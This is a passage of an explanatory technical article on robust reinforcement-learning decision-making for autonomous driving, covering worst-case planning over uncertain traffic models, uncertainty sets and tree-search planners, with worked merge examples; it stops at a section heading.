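# Robust and Safe Decision-Making for Autonomous Driving under Model Uncertainty in Reinforcement Learning

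## What can a self-driving car's decision model get wrong?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program takes actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. In autonomous driving, researchers mostly apply it to tactical decisions, such as when to change lanes, whether to give way and how fast to go, and leave route planning and steering to other software. Good tactical decisions depend on what the surrounding traffic will do next, so the program relies on a model of traffic that engineers write by hand or fit to data. This model is partly wrong, and robust decision-making under model uncertainty is the study of how to avoid collisions despite its errors. The main methods are planning for the worst case among several plausible models, training against disturbances, penalising actions whose value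 is uncertain, planning with predictions of known reliability, and handing control to a simpler rule-based driver.

### A merge as a decision problem

A car on a slip road has to join a motorway lane just ahead of another car, whose driver may or may not brake to make room. The merging car is the *ego vehicle*, the vehicle whose decisions are being modelled. The standard model of its decision problem is a *Markov decision process* (MDP).

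Leurent (2020), in *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Behavioural Planning in Autonomous Driving*, describes a simple decision model. The state $s$ lists the position, forward speed and heading of the ego vehicle and of every vehicle nearby. There are five actions: change to the left lane, change to the right lane, drive faster, drive slower, or keep the present speed and lane. The ego vehicle picks one each second and plans about a dozen seconds ahead. A transition model $P(s' \mid s, a)$, which includes the chance that the driver behind yields, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$. The reward $R$ is 1 at full speed, 0 after a collision and 0.5 otherwise. A discount factor $\gamma \in [0, 1)$ makes later rewards count for less.

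A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives an action for each state. The *return* is the discounted sum of rewards that the ego vehicle collects under a policy, and the *Q-value* of an action is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards:

$$G^\pi = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t), \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G^\pi \mid s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\,\right].$$

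An optimal policy takes the action with the highest optimal Q-value $Q^\star$ in every state. The Bellman equation defines $Q^\star$ recursively, as the reward now plus the discounted value of acting optimally from the next state on:

$$Q^\star(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[ R(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^\star(s',a') \right].$$

As an example with invented numbers, suppose that $\gamma = 0.9$ in the merge and that the driver behind yields with probability $p$. If the ego vehicle merges at once and the driver yields, it travels at full speed from then on and collects $1/(1-0.9) = 10$. If the driver does not yield, it crashes and collects nothing. Merging at once therefore has a Q-value of $10p$. Letting the other car pass means driving below full speed for three seconds, so waiting is worth $0.5\,(1 + 0.9 + 0.81) + 0.9^3 \cdot 10 \approx 8.65$. Merging is better than waiting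 when $p$ is above about 0.86.

No sensor can measure $p$. Strictly, the driver's intention ought to be part of the state, because it affects what happens next. Leurent leaves it out and treats it as an unknown parameter of the transition model. The alternative is a partially observable MDP, in which the program keeps a probability distribution over whatever it cannot observe. One of the planners in Hoel's *Decision-Making in Autonomous Driving using Reinforcement Learning* (2021) partly does this by estimating each driver's parameters from how that driver has moved so far.

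### Two meanings of "model"

*Model-based* reinforcement learning first estimates the transition probabilities from a record of observed transitions. It chooses the estimate $\hat P$ that makes the record most likely, then plans as if $\hat P$ were correct. For the merge, the estimate comes from counting how often drivers yielded in similar situations.

*Model-free* reinforcement learning skips that step. In the deep Q-network (DQN) algorithm, a common choice for tactical driving, a neural network with weights $\theta$ takes in a state and puts out a Q-value for each action. Training adjusts the weights to shrink the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation on stored experiences $(s, a, r, s')$:

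$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-) - Q(s,a;\theta)\right)^2\right],$$

where $\theta^-$ is an older copy of the weights, which the algorithm holds fixed for a while to keep training stable.

In papers on model uncertainty, "the model" may mean a transition model or a value network. *Identify, Estimate and Bound the Uncertainty of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses the term for uncertainty about a trained network. The name "model-free" is a little misleading, because a driving policy trained with a model-free algorithm such as DQN usually gets its experience in a simulator, where the other cars follow a model of human driving. Errors in that model reach the policy through the training data, even though the algorithm uses no explicit transition probabilities.

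### Four sources of error

Several things can be wrong when the ego vehicle decides to merge. The designer may have misjudged other drivers, for example by setting the probability $p$ that they yield to 0.95 when on this road it is 0.80. There may also be too little data. Drivers who yield four times in five will still yield ten times in a row about one time in nine, so a short record can suggest that they always yield. The network may fit its data badly, which makes its Q-values inaccurate even where data are plentiful. Finally, the sensors may report a gap of 12 metres when the true gap is 9.

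Researchers sort a decision model's errors by whether more knowledge would remove them. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from limited knowledge, and more data or training can reduce it. Hoel gives the example of a program trained only on normal driving that then encounters an accident or a speeding driver. *Aleatoric uncertainty* is randomness in the outcome itself, as when a building hides the cross street, and further training does not reduce it.

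A wrong driver model, too little data and a poorly fitted network are sources of epistemic uncertainty, the subject here. Sensor noise is aleatoric, at least for the decision program, because longer training does not make the radar more accurate. Leurent assumes noise-free measurements, and Zhou and colleagues distinguish sensor error from the uncertainty they estimate.

Uncertainty about the other driver's choice is partly aleatoric and partly epistemic. If drivers in this situation yield 80% of the time, uncertainty about whether this one will yield is aleatoric, while not knowing the 80% figure is epistemic. The division also depends on what the state description includes. If it includes the last half minute of a particular driver's tailgating, the program can predict that driver's choice better than it could from the general figure. Zhou and colleagues separately estimate the uncertainty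 due to data shortage and network fit. For the first, they resample the training data to see how much the Q-values depend on which cases it includes. For the second, they train several networks from different random starting weights to see how much the outputs differ.

More data will not fix a driver model whose form is wrong, though. Someone has to change the formula, and driving research very often uses one of two formulas.

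### The standard rules for simulated drivers

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing, in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, introduced the *Intelligent Driver Model* (IDM) in 2000 as a rule for how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car in front. For speed $v$, desired speed $v_0$, gap $d$ and a desired gap $d^\star$ that grows with speed and with how fast the gap is closing, the acceleration is

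$$\dot v = a\left[1 - \left(\frac{v}{v_0}\right)^{\delta} - \left(\frac{d^\star}{d}\right)^2\right],$$

where $a$ is the driver's maximum acceleration and the exponent $\delta$ sets how early acceleration tails off.

*MOBIL*, short for "minimizing overall braking induced by lane change", permits a lane change only if the new follower would not have to brake harder than a set safe limit. *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (2010) explains that the driver's own gain in acceleration, plus a politeness factor times the gain or loss of the two affected neighbours, must also exceed a switching threshold.

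Many simulators use these rules to control traffic, and the rules also serve as baselines and fallback policies. In Hoel's highway experiments, IDM and MOBIL control the surrounding traffic and also provide the baseline for his learned policies.

*Discrete Contrastive Learning for Diffusion Policies in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that an IDM car, driving among other IDM cars on four simulated copies of real roads, never crashed. But IDM failed to match recorded human trajectories, even with parameters learned from data. IDM is a particular problem for the merge because it accounts only for the car ahead in its own lane. It has no term for a car alongside on the slip road, and once that car cuts in, the braking term grows without limit as the gap shrinks. Suppose an IDM car is travelling at its desired speed of 25 m/s, with a time gap of 1.5 seconds, a standstill distance of 2 metres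 and $a = 1$ m/s². If a car at the same speed cuts in 5 metres ahead, the formula gives about 62 m/s² of braking. The hardest braking among the actions in Hoel's highway experiments is 9 m/s². Unless the simulator caps the braking, a learning program will find that cutting in is safe.

### Why an optimal policy seeks out the errors

Leurent, Blanco and colleagues (2019), in *Approximate Robust Control of Uncertain Dynamical Systems*, use *nominal model* for the single estimate $\hat P$ that a planner treats as true. The planner then maximises expected return under $\hat P$ and ignores the difference between $\hat P$ and the real traffic, a neglect called *model bias*.

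Model errors in opposite directions don't cancel out, because the planner chooses the action with the highest estimated value. Suppose all five actions are equally good, and each estimated Q-value is independently too high or too low by 1, with equal probability. Each estimate is then correct on average, but the highest of the five is too high by 1 unless all five are too low, which has a 1 in 32 chance. The estimate for the chosen action is therefore too high by 0.94 on average. A dozen decisions with five options each make about 244 million action sequences, so a search through them has far more chances to find an overestimate. In the merge, a nominal $p$ of 0.95 gives merging a value of 9.5, so the ego vehicle merges. If the true $p$ is 0.80, merging is worth 8.0, less than waiting. An error in the other direction would have made the vehicle wait a few seconds.

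*RENEW* (2026) defines *model exploitation* as a policy finding transitions that the learned model misestimates and using them to reach high returns that do not carry over to the real environment. *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning; Lessons We've Learned* (2021) explains that in robotics too, optimising over actions finds the regions where the model is wrongly optimistic. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from fixed datasets, adds that a policy which departs from the behaviour in the data reaches states the data do not cover, where the model is more likely to be wrong.

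The harm from model errors depends on how far ahead the program trusts its model. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) compared a policy's return under the learned model with its return in the actual environment and found that the policy did not exploit the model's errors. Its method uses the model only for short stretches. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on a task of swinging up a two-link pendulum, and attributes this to a short horizon and replanning at every step. Both results are for simulated control tasks in which a bad step is usually recoverable. On the road, replanning a second later helps correct a slight drift towards a neighbouring car, but it doesn't help once the car has pulled out in front of a driver who isn't braking.

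Model-free policies have a similar problem. Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, argue that a policy trained against IDM traffic can learn to exploit its regularities, and that testing in IDM traffic will not reveal this. Their measurements are of a policy trained among copies of itself, which scored 59.5 out of 100 among those copies and 46.7 among IDM cars on interaction-heavy scenes. They interpret such drops as overfitting to the training opponents, which is probably part of the explanation. But the score of a plain IDM planner, which involves no training, also fell, from 20.5 to 15.1, so some of the drop must come from IDM traffic being harder to drive in.

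A merging policy in *Markov Potential Game and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) did better, with no collisions and no failed merges, whether the other cars used the learned policy or IDM. In both cases, the other cars react to the vehicle in front of them, so these results do not cover a driver looking at a phone.

Using a more realistic driver model, the obvious remedy, does not always produce a better policy. In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) fitted a range of driver models to recordings from German motorways, trained a DQN policy against each, and tested the policies against models fitted to separate recordings. The usual measures of realism did not consistently predict which driver model would produce the better policy, and training against a different distribution of behaviour sometimes beat training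 against the true one. A plausible reason is that realistic traffic contains few of the awkward encounters from which a policy learns most. The size of a model's error is a poor guide to the damage it does, which depends on whether the error changes a decision and how much harm that decision can cause.

### A small average loss and a rare collision

In the merge example, using $p = 0.95$ when the true value is 0.80 lowers the expected return from 8.65 to 8.0, a loss of about 7%. It also leads to a crash in one merge out of five. These crashes have little effect on the return because the only penalty for a crash is the reward that the ego vehicle would have earned by driving on. Even with the exact value of $p$, a planner would merge at $p = 0.9$, where one attempt in ten ends in a crash.

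Leurent and colleagues measured the same gap in simulated driving, over 100 episodes. A planner given the true behaviour of the other drivers had a mean return of 10.84. A nominal planner, which picked one plausible model at random and planned as if it were correct, had a mean return of 9.95, about 8% less. Their worst-case returns were 9.83 and 1.99, respectively. Every second without a collision earns at least half a point, so a return of 2 is about what a car would earn if it crashed early. The worst case from 100 episodes is a noisy statistic, but noise doesn't explain a difference this large.

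Raising the penalty for a collision helps up to a point. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) trained three policies by the same method with different penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. All three reached their goals more than 95% of the time, but their collision rates ranged from 0% to 4.4%. In the merge, a penalty of 100 for a crash would raise the required $p$ from 0.86 to about 0.99. That threshold is more sensible, but the program still compares it with its own estimate of $p$, which the penalty does not correct.

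The estimate is also likely to be worst in the situations where a mistake is most dangerous. Hoel suggests that some of the situations that lead to collisions are so rare in training that the program's epistemic uncertainty about them stays high, even when they fall within the range of traffic it trained on. Testing can also miss rare failures. A policy that crashes once in a thousand merges will complete a hundred test merges without a collision about nine times in ten.

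## How does a robust Markov decision process choose for the worst case?

A nominal model gives the merging car one value for $p$, the probability that the driver behind yields. A *robust MDP* works with a range of models instead, and judges each policy by its return under the least favourable one. The transition models that the designer holds to be possible form the *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ (many papers say "ambiguity set"), and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case:

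$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}}\ \mathbb{E}_{P}\left[G^\pi\right].$$

If $\mathcal{P}$ contains only the nominal model, this is the ordinary planning problem. The idea goes back to Satia and Lave in 1973, though most of the theory dates from 2005 onwards.

Papers usually describe the inner minimum as the move of an *adversary*, an imaginary opponent who sees the policy and then picks the model in the set that gives it the lowest expected return. The adversary is a device for computing a guarantee and does not imply that other drivers are hostile. If the true model is in the set, the policy's expected return under it cannot be below the worst case. An exercise in *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) extends this guarantee to sets built from random data. If such a set contains the true model with probability 95%, the guarantee holds with probability at least 95%.

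The "worst case" here is the worst model, not the worst outcome. Under each model, the planner still averages over all possible outcomes, including collisions. In *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets*, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2026) describe such a decision-maker as risk neutral but averse to ambiguity.

### The merge with a range of probabilities

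Reduce the merge to a single decision with new invented payoffs. A successful merge pays 10, a collision costs 100, and waiting pays 5, because the ego vehicle may have to stop at the end of the slip road. Merging is then worth

$$10p - 100(1-p) = 110p - 100.$$

With a nominal $p$ of 0.98, merging is worth 7.8 and waiting is worth 5, so a nominal planner merges. If $p$ may be as low as 0.90, merging is worth −1 in the worst case, so a robust planner waits. The two actions have equal value when $110p - 100 = 5$, at a $p$ of about 0.955.

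Only the lower end of the range affects the decision. Ranges of 0.90 to 1.00 and 0.90 to 0.91 lead to the same choice, although the first includes the possibility that almost everyone yields. A robust planner whose lowest $p$ is 0.96 merges, accepting a collision risk of up to 4%. Robustness protects it against a wrong $p$, but how much risk it takes at the worst $p$ still depends on the payoffs.

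### The robust Bellman equation

A real encounter takes several decisions, and a transition model then contains one probability distribution for every pair of state and action. Trying every policy against every model is hopeless. Iyengar, and separately Nilim and El Ghaoui, showed in 2005 that dynamic programming still works if the adversary can choose each of those distributions independently of the others. Formally, the set is a product of smaller sets,

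$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{s,a} \mathcal{P}_{s,a},$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ holds the possible distributions of the next state after action $a$ in state $s$. This property is *(s,a)-rectangularity*. The name comes from geometry: in a rectangle, the choice of $x$ puts no limit on the choice of $y$.

The derivation starts from the ordinary Bellman equation, where the future enters as an average of the values $V(s')$ of the next states, weighted by their probabilities. Weights are never negative, so lowering any $V(s')$ can only lower the average. Under rectangularity, the adversary can therefore make every later value as low as possible first, without using up any freedom at the present step, and then choose the present distribution to put as much weight as it can on the low values. If the ego vehicle comes back to the same state, the adversary faces the same problem again and has no reason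 to choose differently. One minimisation over whole models thus becomes many small ones. The planner's best reply at each state is the action with the highest remaining value, which gives

$$Q_{\text{rob}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s') \max_{a'} Q_{\text{rob}}(s',a').$$

The only difference from the ordinary Bellman equation is the minimum, which picks the least favourable distribution for this one state and action.

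*Robust value iteration* solves the equation by starting with any guess for $Q_{\text{rob}}$, putting it into the right-hand side, and repeating with the result. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, as in the ordinary case. With $\gamma = 0.9$, 44 passes bring the error below 1% of its initial value. Grand-Clément also shows that under (s,a)-rectangularity some optimal policy is a fixed rule without randomness, and that it does not matter whether the planner or the adversary moves first.

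### Four shapes of uncertainty set

The inner minimisation in the equation depends on the shape of $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$. Most sets are centred on the nominal distribution $\hat P$ and limit how far a model $P$ may depart from it.

| Set | Limit on the model | Can it give probability to an outcome that $\hat P$ rules out? |
|---|---|---|
| Interval | Each $P(s')$ lies between a lower and an upper bound | Only if that outcome's upper bound is above zero |
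| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \sum_{s'} \lvert P(s') - \hat P(s') \rvert \le \sigma$ | Yes, up to $\sigma$ |
| Chi-squared | $\sum_{s'} (P(s') - \hat P(s'))^2 / \hat P(s') \le \sigma$ | No |
| Wasserstein | Amount of probability moved, times the distance it moves, is at most $\sigma$ | Yes, more easily for outcomes close to likely ones |

When transition probabilities are given as intervals, the worst case can be found by sorting the next states. Course slides from PRISM, a software tool for verifying probabilistic systems, describe a procedure that sorts these states from worst to best, then gives each in turn as much probability as the bounds allow while leaving the others their minimum. Suppose the merge has three outcomes. The driver yields with a probability between 0.90 and 0.98 (worth 10), brakes late and forces the ego vehicle back with a probability between 0.01 and 0.08 (worth 4),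 or collides with it with a probability between 0.01 and 0.04 (worth −100). The worst-case model assigns a probability of 0.04 to the collision and 0.06 to late braking, because yielding must keep at least 0.90. Merging is then worth 5.24, slightly more than waiting.

A total-variation set of radius $\sigma$ lets the adversary move at most $\sigma$ of probability, which it takes from the best outcomes and gives to the worst. In the two-outcome merge, $\sigma = 0.08$ takes $p$ from 0.98 to 0.90. With thousands of possible next states, a direct search over distributions would be slow. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, give an equivalent problem with a single unknown:

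$$\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} P(s') V(s') = \max_{\alpha} \left\{ \sum_{s'} \hat P(s') \min(V(s'), \alpha) - \sigma \left( \alpha - \min_{s'} V(s') \right) \right\}.$$

The unknown $\alpha$ caps the values. The first term is the nominal average after lowering every value above $\alpha$ to $\alpha$. The second term is the loss from moving probability $\sigma$ from a value of $\alpha$ to the worst state. In the merge, the best $\alpha$ is 10, and the formula gives $7.8 - 0.08 \times 110 = -1$, as before.

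The worst state in that formula can be any state. On an empty motorway, a total-variation set with $\sigma = 0.08$ still allows an 8% chance of a collision at each decision, which is unrealistically high. A designer can shrink the radius in such states or rule out impossible transitions. The PRISM slides do the latter for intervals by requiring each transition to be possible in every model or in none.

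Chi-squared sets avoid the phantom collision because they divide by $\hat P$, so an outcome with zero nominal probability stays at zero. They also allow a larger change in probability when the outcome is more uncertain under the nominal model. The radius of about 0.33 that lowers $p$ from 0.98 to 0.90 would lower it from 0.50 to 0.21. But if the nominal model wrongly rules out a collision, a chi-squared set of any radius also rules it out.

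Wasserstein sets use the distance between states. Moving probability from "the gap closes to 9 metres" to "the gap closes to 8 metres" uses less of the radius than moving the same amount to "the cars touch". This works well for errors in speed and position but less well for a driver's change of mind, because yielding and not yielding can look alike for the first half second and then lead to very different outcomes. The designer also has to decide how many metres of position count as much as one metre per second of speed.

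Learning a robust policy doesn't always require more data than learning an ordinary one. For total variation sets, Chi and colleagues report that finding a near-optimal robust policy takes at most about as many simulated transitions as finding a near-optimal ordinary one, and fewer when the radius $\sigma$ is well above $1-\gamma$. For chi-squared sets, it can take many more at some radii. These results take the radius as given and count samples from the nominal model, so they don't cover the data needed to establish that real traffic lies inside the set.

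### How wide the set should be

With counts of what drivers did, statistics can supply the width. Suppose that $N$ drivers faced the same situation. The PRISM slides use Hoeffding's inequality, a bound on how far an observed frequency strays from the true probability. With an accepted error rate of $\eta$, the true probability lies within

$$\delta = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\eta)}{2N}}$$

of the observed frequency, except with probability at most $\eta$.

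If 294 of 300 recorded drivers (98%) yielded and $\eta = 0.05$, then $\delta$ is 0.078 and the lower end of the interval is 0.90. The robust planner waits, because merging becomes as good as waiting only when the lower end reaches 0.955. That would take a record of about 2,850 drivers with the same yielding rate.

Hoeffding's inequality has to hold for every probability, so it is loose for probabilities near 0 or 1. An exact binomial interval at the same 95% level, computed from the same 300 drivers, has a lower end of about 0.957, which is high enough for the planner to merge. The PRISM slides likewise describe sets built from the likelihood of the data as less conservative than intervals. The collision probabilities that matter most in driving are close to zero, where a loose bound can make the planner more cautious than the data require.

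A guarantee for a whole policy requires every interval to contain the true value, so the method in the slides divides the error rate among all the uncertain transitions. With 1,000 transitions, each interval becomes about 70% wider. That is a small increase for so many transitions, but each one also needs its own observations, and many dangerous ones will have hardly any.

The calculation also assumes that the recorded drivers resemble those the car will meet. Three hundred merges on a dry commuter route are weak evidence of how lorry drivers behave in the rain. A formula that uses only $N$ and $\eta$ cannot widen the interval to account for this difference, so someone has to add the margin by judgement.

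### A driver whose type keeps changing

Rectangularity makes the equation solvable, but it fits driving badly. A driver who is in a hurry is normally still in a hurry three seconds later. A rectangular set cannot express this, because it lets the adversary choose the driver's behaviour independently in each state.

For example, a plan might have two steps and face one of two types of driver. The steps give rewards of 1 and then 0 with the first type, and 0 and then 1 with the second, so the total is 1 with either type. A rectangular planner assumes that an adversary can switch the driver's type between steps. The adversary would choose the second type for the first step and the first type for the second step, reducing the total to 0. The planner would therefore prefer a safe alternative worth 0.5, giving up half of the return it was certain to get if the driver's type stayed fixed.

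In a similar example from the PRISM slides, a system must reach a goal in exactly two steps. One plan succeeds with probability $p(1-p)$, where $p$ lies between 0.4 and 0.6. Its worst case is $0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.24$ if $p$ stays the same, but $0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.16$ if $p$ can change between the steps. Another plan always has a success probability of 0.2, so which plan has the better worst case depends on whether $p$ can change. According to the slides, an adversary that changes $p$ between steps is often unrealistic, but not always, depending on time scales. Weather and tyre grip barely change during a merge, but a driver's attention can, so a model in which behaviour never changes would also be wrong.

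Ignoring such links between states is conservative. The rectangular set contains every model in the linked set, plus others, so its worst-case value cannot be higher. The computed guarantee remains valid, but it may be too low to help choose between actions.

A planner that treats the type as fixed can also learn it. Grand-Clément gives an example with two possible models. The planner faces the same choice between two actions every two steps. One action leads to a reward of 1 and the other to no reward, and which one is rewarded depends on the model. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random with equal probability each time, for a worst-case return of 2.37 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy with memory chooses at random once, then uses the result to pick the rewarded action every time after that, which raises the return to 4.29. Human drivers do something similar when they signal,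 edge towards the line and watch whether the car behind slows down.

### The price of dropping rectangularity

Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that finding the policy with the best worst-case return is NP-hard for general uncertainty sets, so no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. Even computing the worst-case return of one fixed policy is NP-hard.

Grand-Clément presents a proof that turns a routing puzzle into a robust MDP. Each place in a network becomes a state, and only home gives a reward. The policy has no effect, because the adversary chooses the transition probabilities along the network's links. These choices are tied together by a condition that the probabilities into each state must also sum to 1. The adversary tries to keep the traveller away from home as long as possible, and the longest possible trip visits every other place before going home.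 The worst-case return therefore reaches its lowest possible value exactly when such a tour exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

The result concerns sets of arbitrary shape, but a short list of driver types is much easier to handle. With five types, evaluating a fixed policy takes five ordinary evaluations. Finding the best policy is still difficult because that policy may depend on the whole history of the encounter, and planners for driving often search a tree of action sequences instead.

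Few compromises keep the Bellman equation. Grand-Clément proves that the (s,a) form of the equation gives the right answer for every choice of rewards, starting state and discount factor only if the set, with all mixtures of its members added, is (s,a)-rectangular. A looser version of the equation exists for a looser kind of rectangularity. Ho and colleagues list other special cases that remain solvable, including models in which a few underlying factors, which could include a driver's impatience, determine all the transition probabilities.

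### One budget for several actions

In an *s-rectangular* set, the adversary still chooses separately for each state, but its choices for the different actions in a state may depend on one another. Ho and colleagues study sets with a shared budget. If $d_a$ measures how far the distribution for action $a$ departs from its nominal one, then the departures must satisfy

$$\sum_a d_a(P_{s,a}, \hat P_{s,a}) \le \kappa.$$

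Suppose that the ego vehicle can merge into either of two gaps, each with a nominal yielding probability of 0.98, and that the payoffs are as before. If an (s,a)-rectangular set lets each probability fall by 0.04, merging into either gap has a worst-case value of $110 \times 0.94 - 100 = 3.4$, so the vehicle waits, which is worth 5. Now suppose instead that the adversary has a total reduction of 0.04 to divide between the two gaps. If the vehicle always picks the first gap, the adversary applies the whole reduction to that gap, and the worst case is again 3.4. If the vehicle picks a gap at random with equal probability, the average yielding probability is 0.96 however the adversary divides the reduction. Merging is then worth 5.6, which is more than waiting.

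All of the gain comes from the random choice. This is typical of s-rectangular problems, which may have no optimal deterministic policy. The guarantee also assumes that the adversary knows the probability of each action but not which action is drawn. This assumption is reasonable for a model error, which exists before the car moves, but less reasonable for another driver, who watches the car and reacts. Grand-Clément remarks that randomised policies can be hard to explain to practitioners. They would also be hard to justify to an investigator after a crash.

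Randomness also makes each update harder to compute, because the planner can no longer treat the actions one at a time. Ho and colleagues break the update into small projection problems, each of which finds the smallest change to a distribution that lowers an action's value to a given level. In the example, lowering either gap's value to 5.6 takes a change of 0.02, and the two changes add up to the 0.04 allowed, so 5.6 is the worst-case value. Ho and colleagues give algorithms for sets based on two common norms and on divergences such as Kullback–Leibler. They report solving these problems several orders of magnitude faster than leading commercial solvers, and often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary MDP.

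The tests used synthetic problems and standard benchmarks with a finite list of states. Traffic is much larger, since five vehicles with three quantities each, at ten levels per quantity, already make $10^{15}$ states. That is too many for any method that visits each one. S-rectangularity also doesn't stop a driver's type from changing between steps, because it only links the actions available at one moment. The two-step example needs a link between one moment and the next.

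### Are worst cases too pessimistic?

*Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Abate, Badings and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the general objection to worst-case planning with a drone in uncertain wind. The wind does not depend on the drone's policy, so planning only for the wind that would hurt that policy most may be too cautious. The objection is less clear-cut on the road because other drivers do respond to the ego vehicle, but very few respond in the most harmful way.

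The pessimism also accumulates. If ten drivers in a row each yield with probability 0.98, all ten yield 82% of the time. If the adversary may set each probability to 0.90, that falls to 35%. A long plan through dense traffic can look hopeless even when each assumption is only moderately cautious, and the planner then selects standing still. Standing still at the end of a slip road is also dangerous, but a model that scores waiting as perfectly safe omits that danger.

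Abate and colleagues' own remedy is to compare policies that tie in the worst case by how they perform under the other models. Their example has two actions that lead to a rewarding state, one with probability $\xi$ and the other with probability $2\xi$, where $\xi$ may be anything from 0 to 0.5. In the worst case $\xi$ is 0 and neither action reaches the rewarding state, so a standard robust planner ranks them equally, even though the second is better for every other value of $\xi$. A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy does at least as well under every model and better under some. Abate and colleagues prove that a policy both best-effort and optimal in the worst case always exists for s-rectangular sets, and they compute one with little more work than robust value iteration. Choosing such a policy does not worsen the worst case, so there is little reason not to do it. But it only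 breaks ties, and in the merge there is no tie. Waiting has a worst case of 5 and merging one of −1, so this policy also waits.

A second reply is to change the objective. Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Successor Features*, also call worst-case analysis overly pessimistic, and point to methods that optimise the average over a fraction of the uncertainty set. Suppose that five equally plausible driver models give yielding probabilities of 0.94, 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 1.00. Merging is worth 3.4 under the worst model, so a robust planner waits. Averaged over the worst two models, merging is worth 5.05, so a planner that uses this average merges, and the most extreme model alone no longer determines the choice. This method requires a judgement of how plausible each model is, which a plain uncertainty set does not, and it gives up the strict guarantee. If the 0.94 model is the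 true one, merging was the wrong choice.

The average over the worst fraction of cases is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR). It can also apply to outcomes under a single model, and there it has a close connection with robustness. Take the nominal model with $p = 0.98$ and imagine 100 merges, of which 2 end in a collision. The worst 20 consist of those 2 collisions and 18 successes, with an average of $(-200 + 180)/20 = -1$. The robust planner got the same −1 by letting the yielding probability fall to 0.90. The two numbers agree because looking only at the worst fifth of outcomes makes the collision five times as likely, 10% instead of 2%. In general, for a fraction $\alpha$,

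$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \min_{Q} \left\{ \mathbb{E}_Q[G] \,:\, Q(x) \le P(x)/\alpha \ \text{for every outcome } x \right\},$$

so being averse to risk under one model is the same as being robust to a set of models in which no outcome is more than $1/\alpha$ times as likely as the nominal model makes it.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues extended this to sequences of decisions in 2015. The adversary multiplies the transition probabilities by some factor at each step, but it has a budget: the product of the factors may not exceed $1/\alpha$ along any possible course of events. With $\alpha = 0.2$, it can make one driver's refusal to yield five times as likely, or make each of two drivers' refusals about 2.2 times as likely. A rectangular adversary could use the full factor of five on every driver. The budget therefore addresses the problem of accumulating pessimism, but the planner must track how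 much of it is left as an extra part of the state.

For driving, the main weakness of this approach is that it only multiplies probabilities already in the nominal model. If the simulated follower always brakes in time, cutting in has a collision probability of zero, and no choice of $\alpha$ can raise it. An interval or total-variation set could make the planner more cautious by giving the collision a small probability.

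## How have worst-case planners been built for driving?

Robust value iteration visits every state, and traffic has too many states for that. Its rectangular uncertainty sets also let a driver change type from second to second. Planners for driving avoid the first problem, and sometimes the second, by examining only the futures that can follow from the present traffic. In 2019, Leurent and colleagues built two such planners, one for a short list of driver models and one for a continuous range of driver parameters. Both use deterministic models, in which the present state $s$, the ego vehicle's action $a$ and the drivers' parameters $\theta$ determine the next state, $s' = T_\theta(s,a)$, so all the uncertainty is about $\theta$.

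### Searching a tree of action sequences

Suppose the ego vehicle is approaching a roundabout while another car circulates. That car may leave at the next exit or carry on, and each possibility is one model. The planner for short lists of models grows a tree from the present moment, with one branch for each ego action, so each node represents a sequence of actions. At every node, the planner stores one simulated traffic state for each of the $M$ models, showing how traffic would react to that same sequence.

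Each node at the edge of the tree gets two scores. The lower score $u$ is the discounted reward collected so far under the least favourable model. The upper score $b$ adds the most that the rest of the journey could bring. No reward exceeds 1, so after $d$ steps the remainder is worth at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$:

$$u = \min_{m} \sum_{t=0}^{d-1} \gamma^t r_t^m, \qquad b = u + \frac{\gamma^d}{1-\gamma}.$$

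With $\gamma = 0.9$, a two-step sequence that earns 1 and then 0.5 in its worst model has $u = 1.45$ and $b = 9.55$. Another that causes an immediate collision under one model has $u = 0$ and $b = 8.1$. Both scores use the worst model for each sequence, but $b$ also assumes the highest possible reward at every step not yet simulated. The planner extends the sequence with the highest $b$ by simulating every possible next action under every model, and passes the best scores back up the tree. It repeats this until its computing time runs out, then takes the first action with the highest $u$.

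Extending one node takes one simulated step per action-model pair, so the work grows in proportion to the number of models. The loss from stopping early is at most $\gamma^d/(1-\gamma)$, where $d$ is now the depth of the tree. At $\gamma = 0.9$, halving that bound takes six to seven more levels. If the number of sequences worth exploring grows by 50% at each level, those levels multiply the work by about 14. If all five driving actions always look equally promising, the factor is about 40,000. The method therefore depends on most action sequences looking bad early, which is often true on the road.

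### Why the minimum comes last

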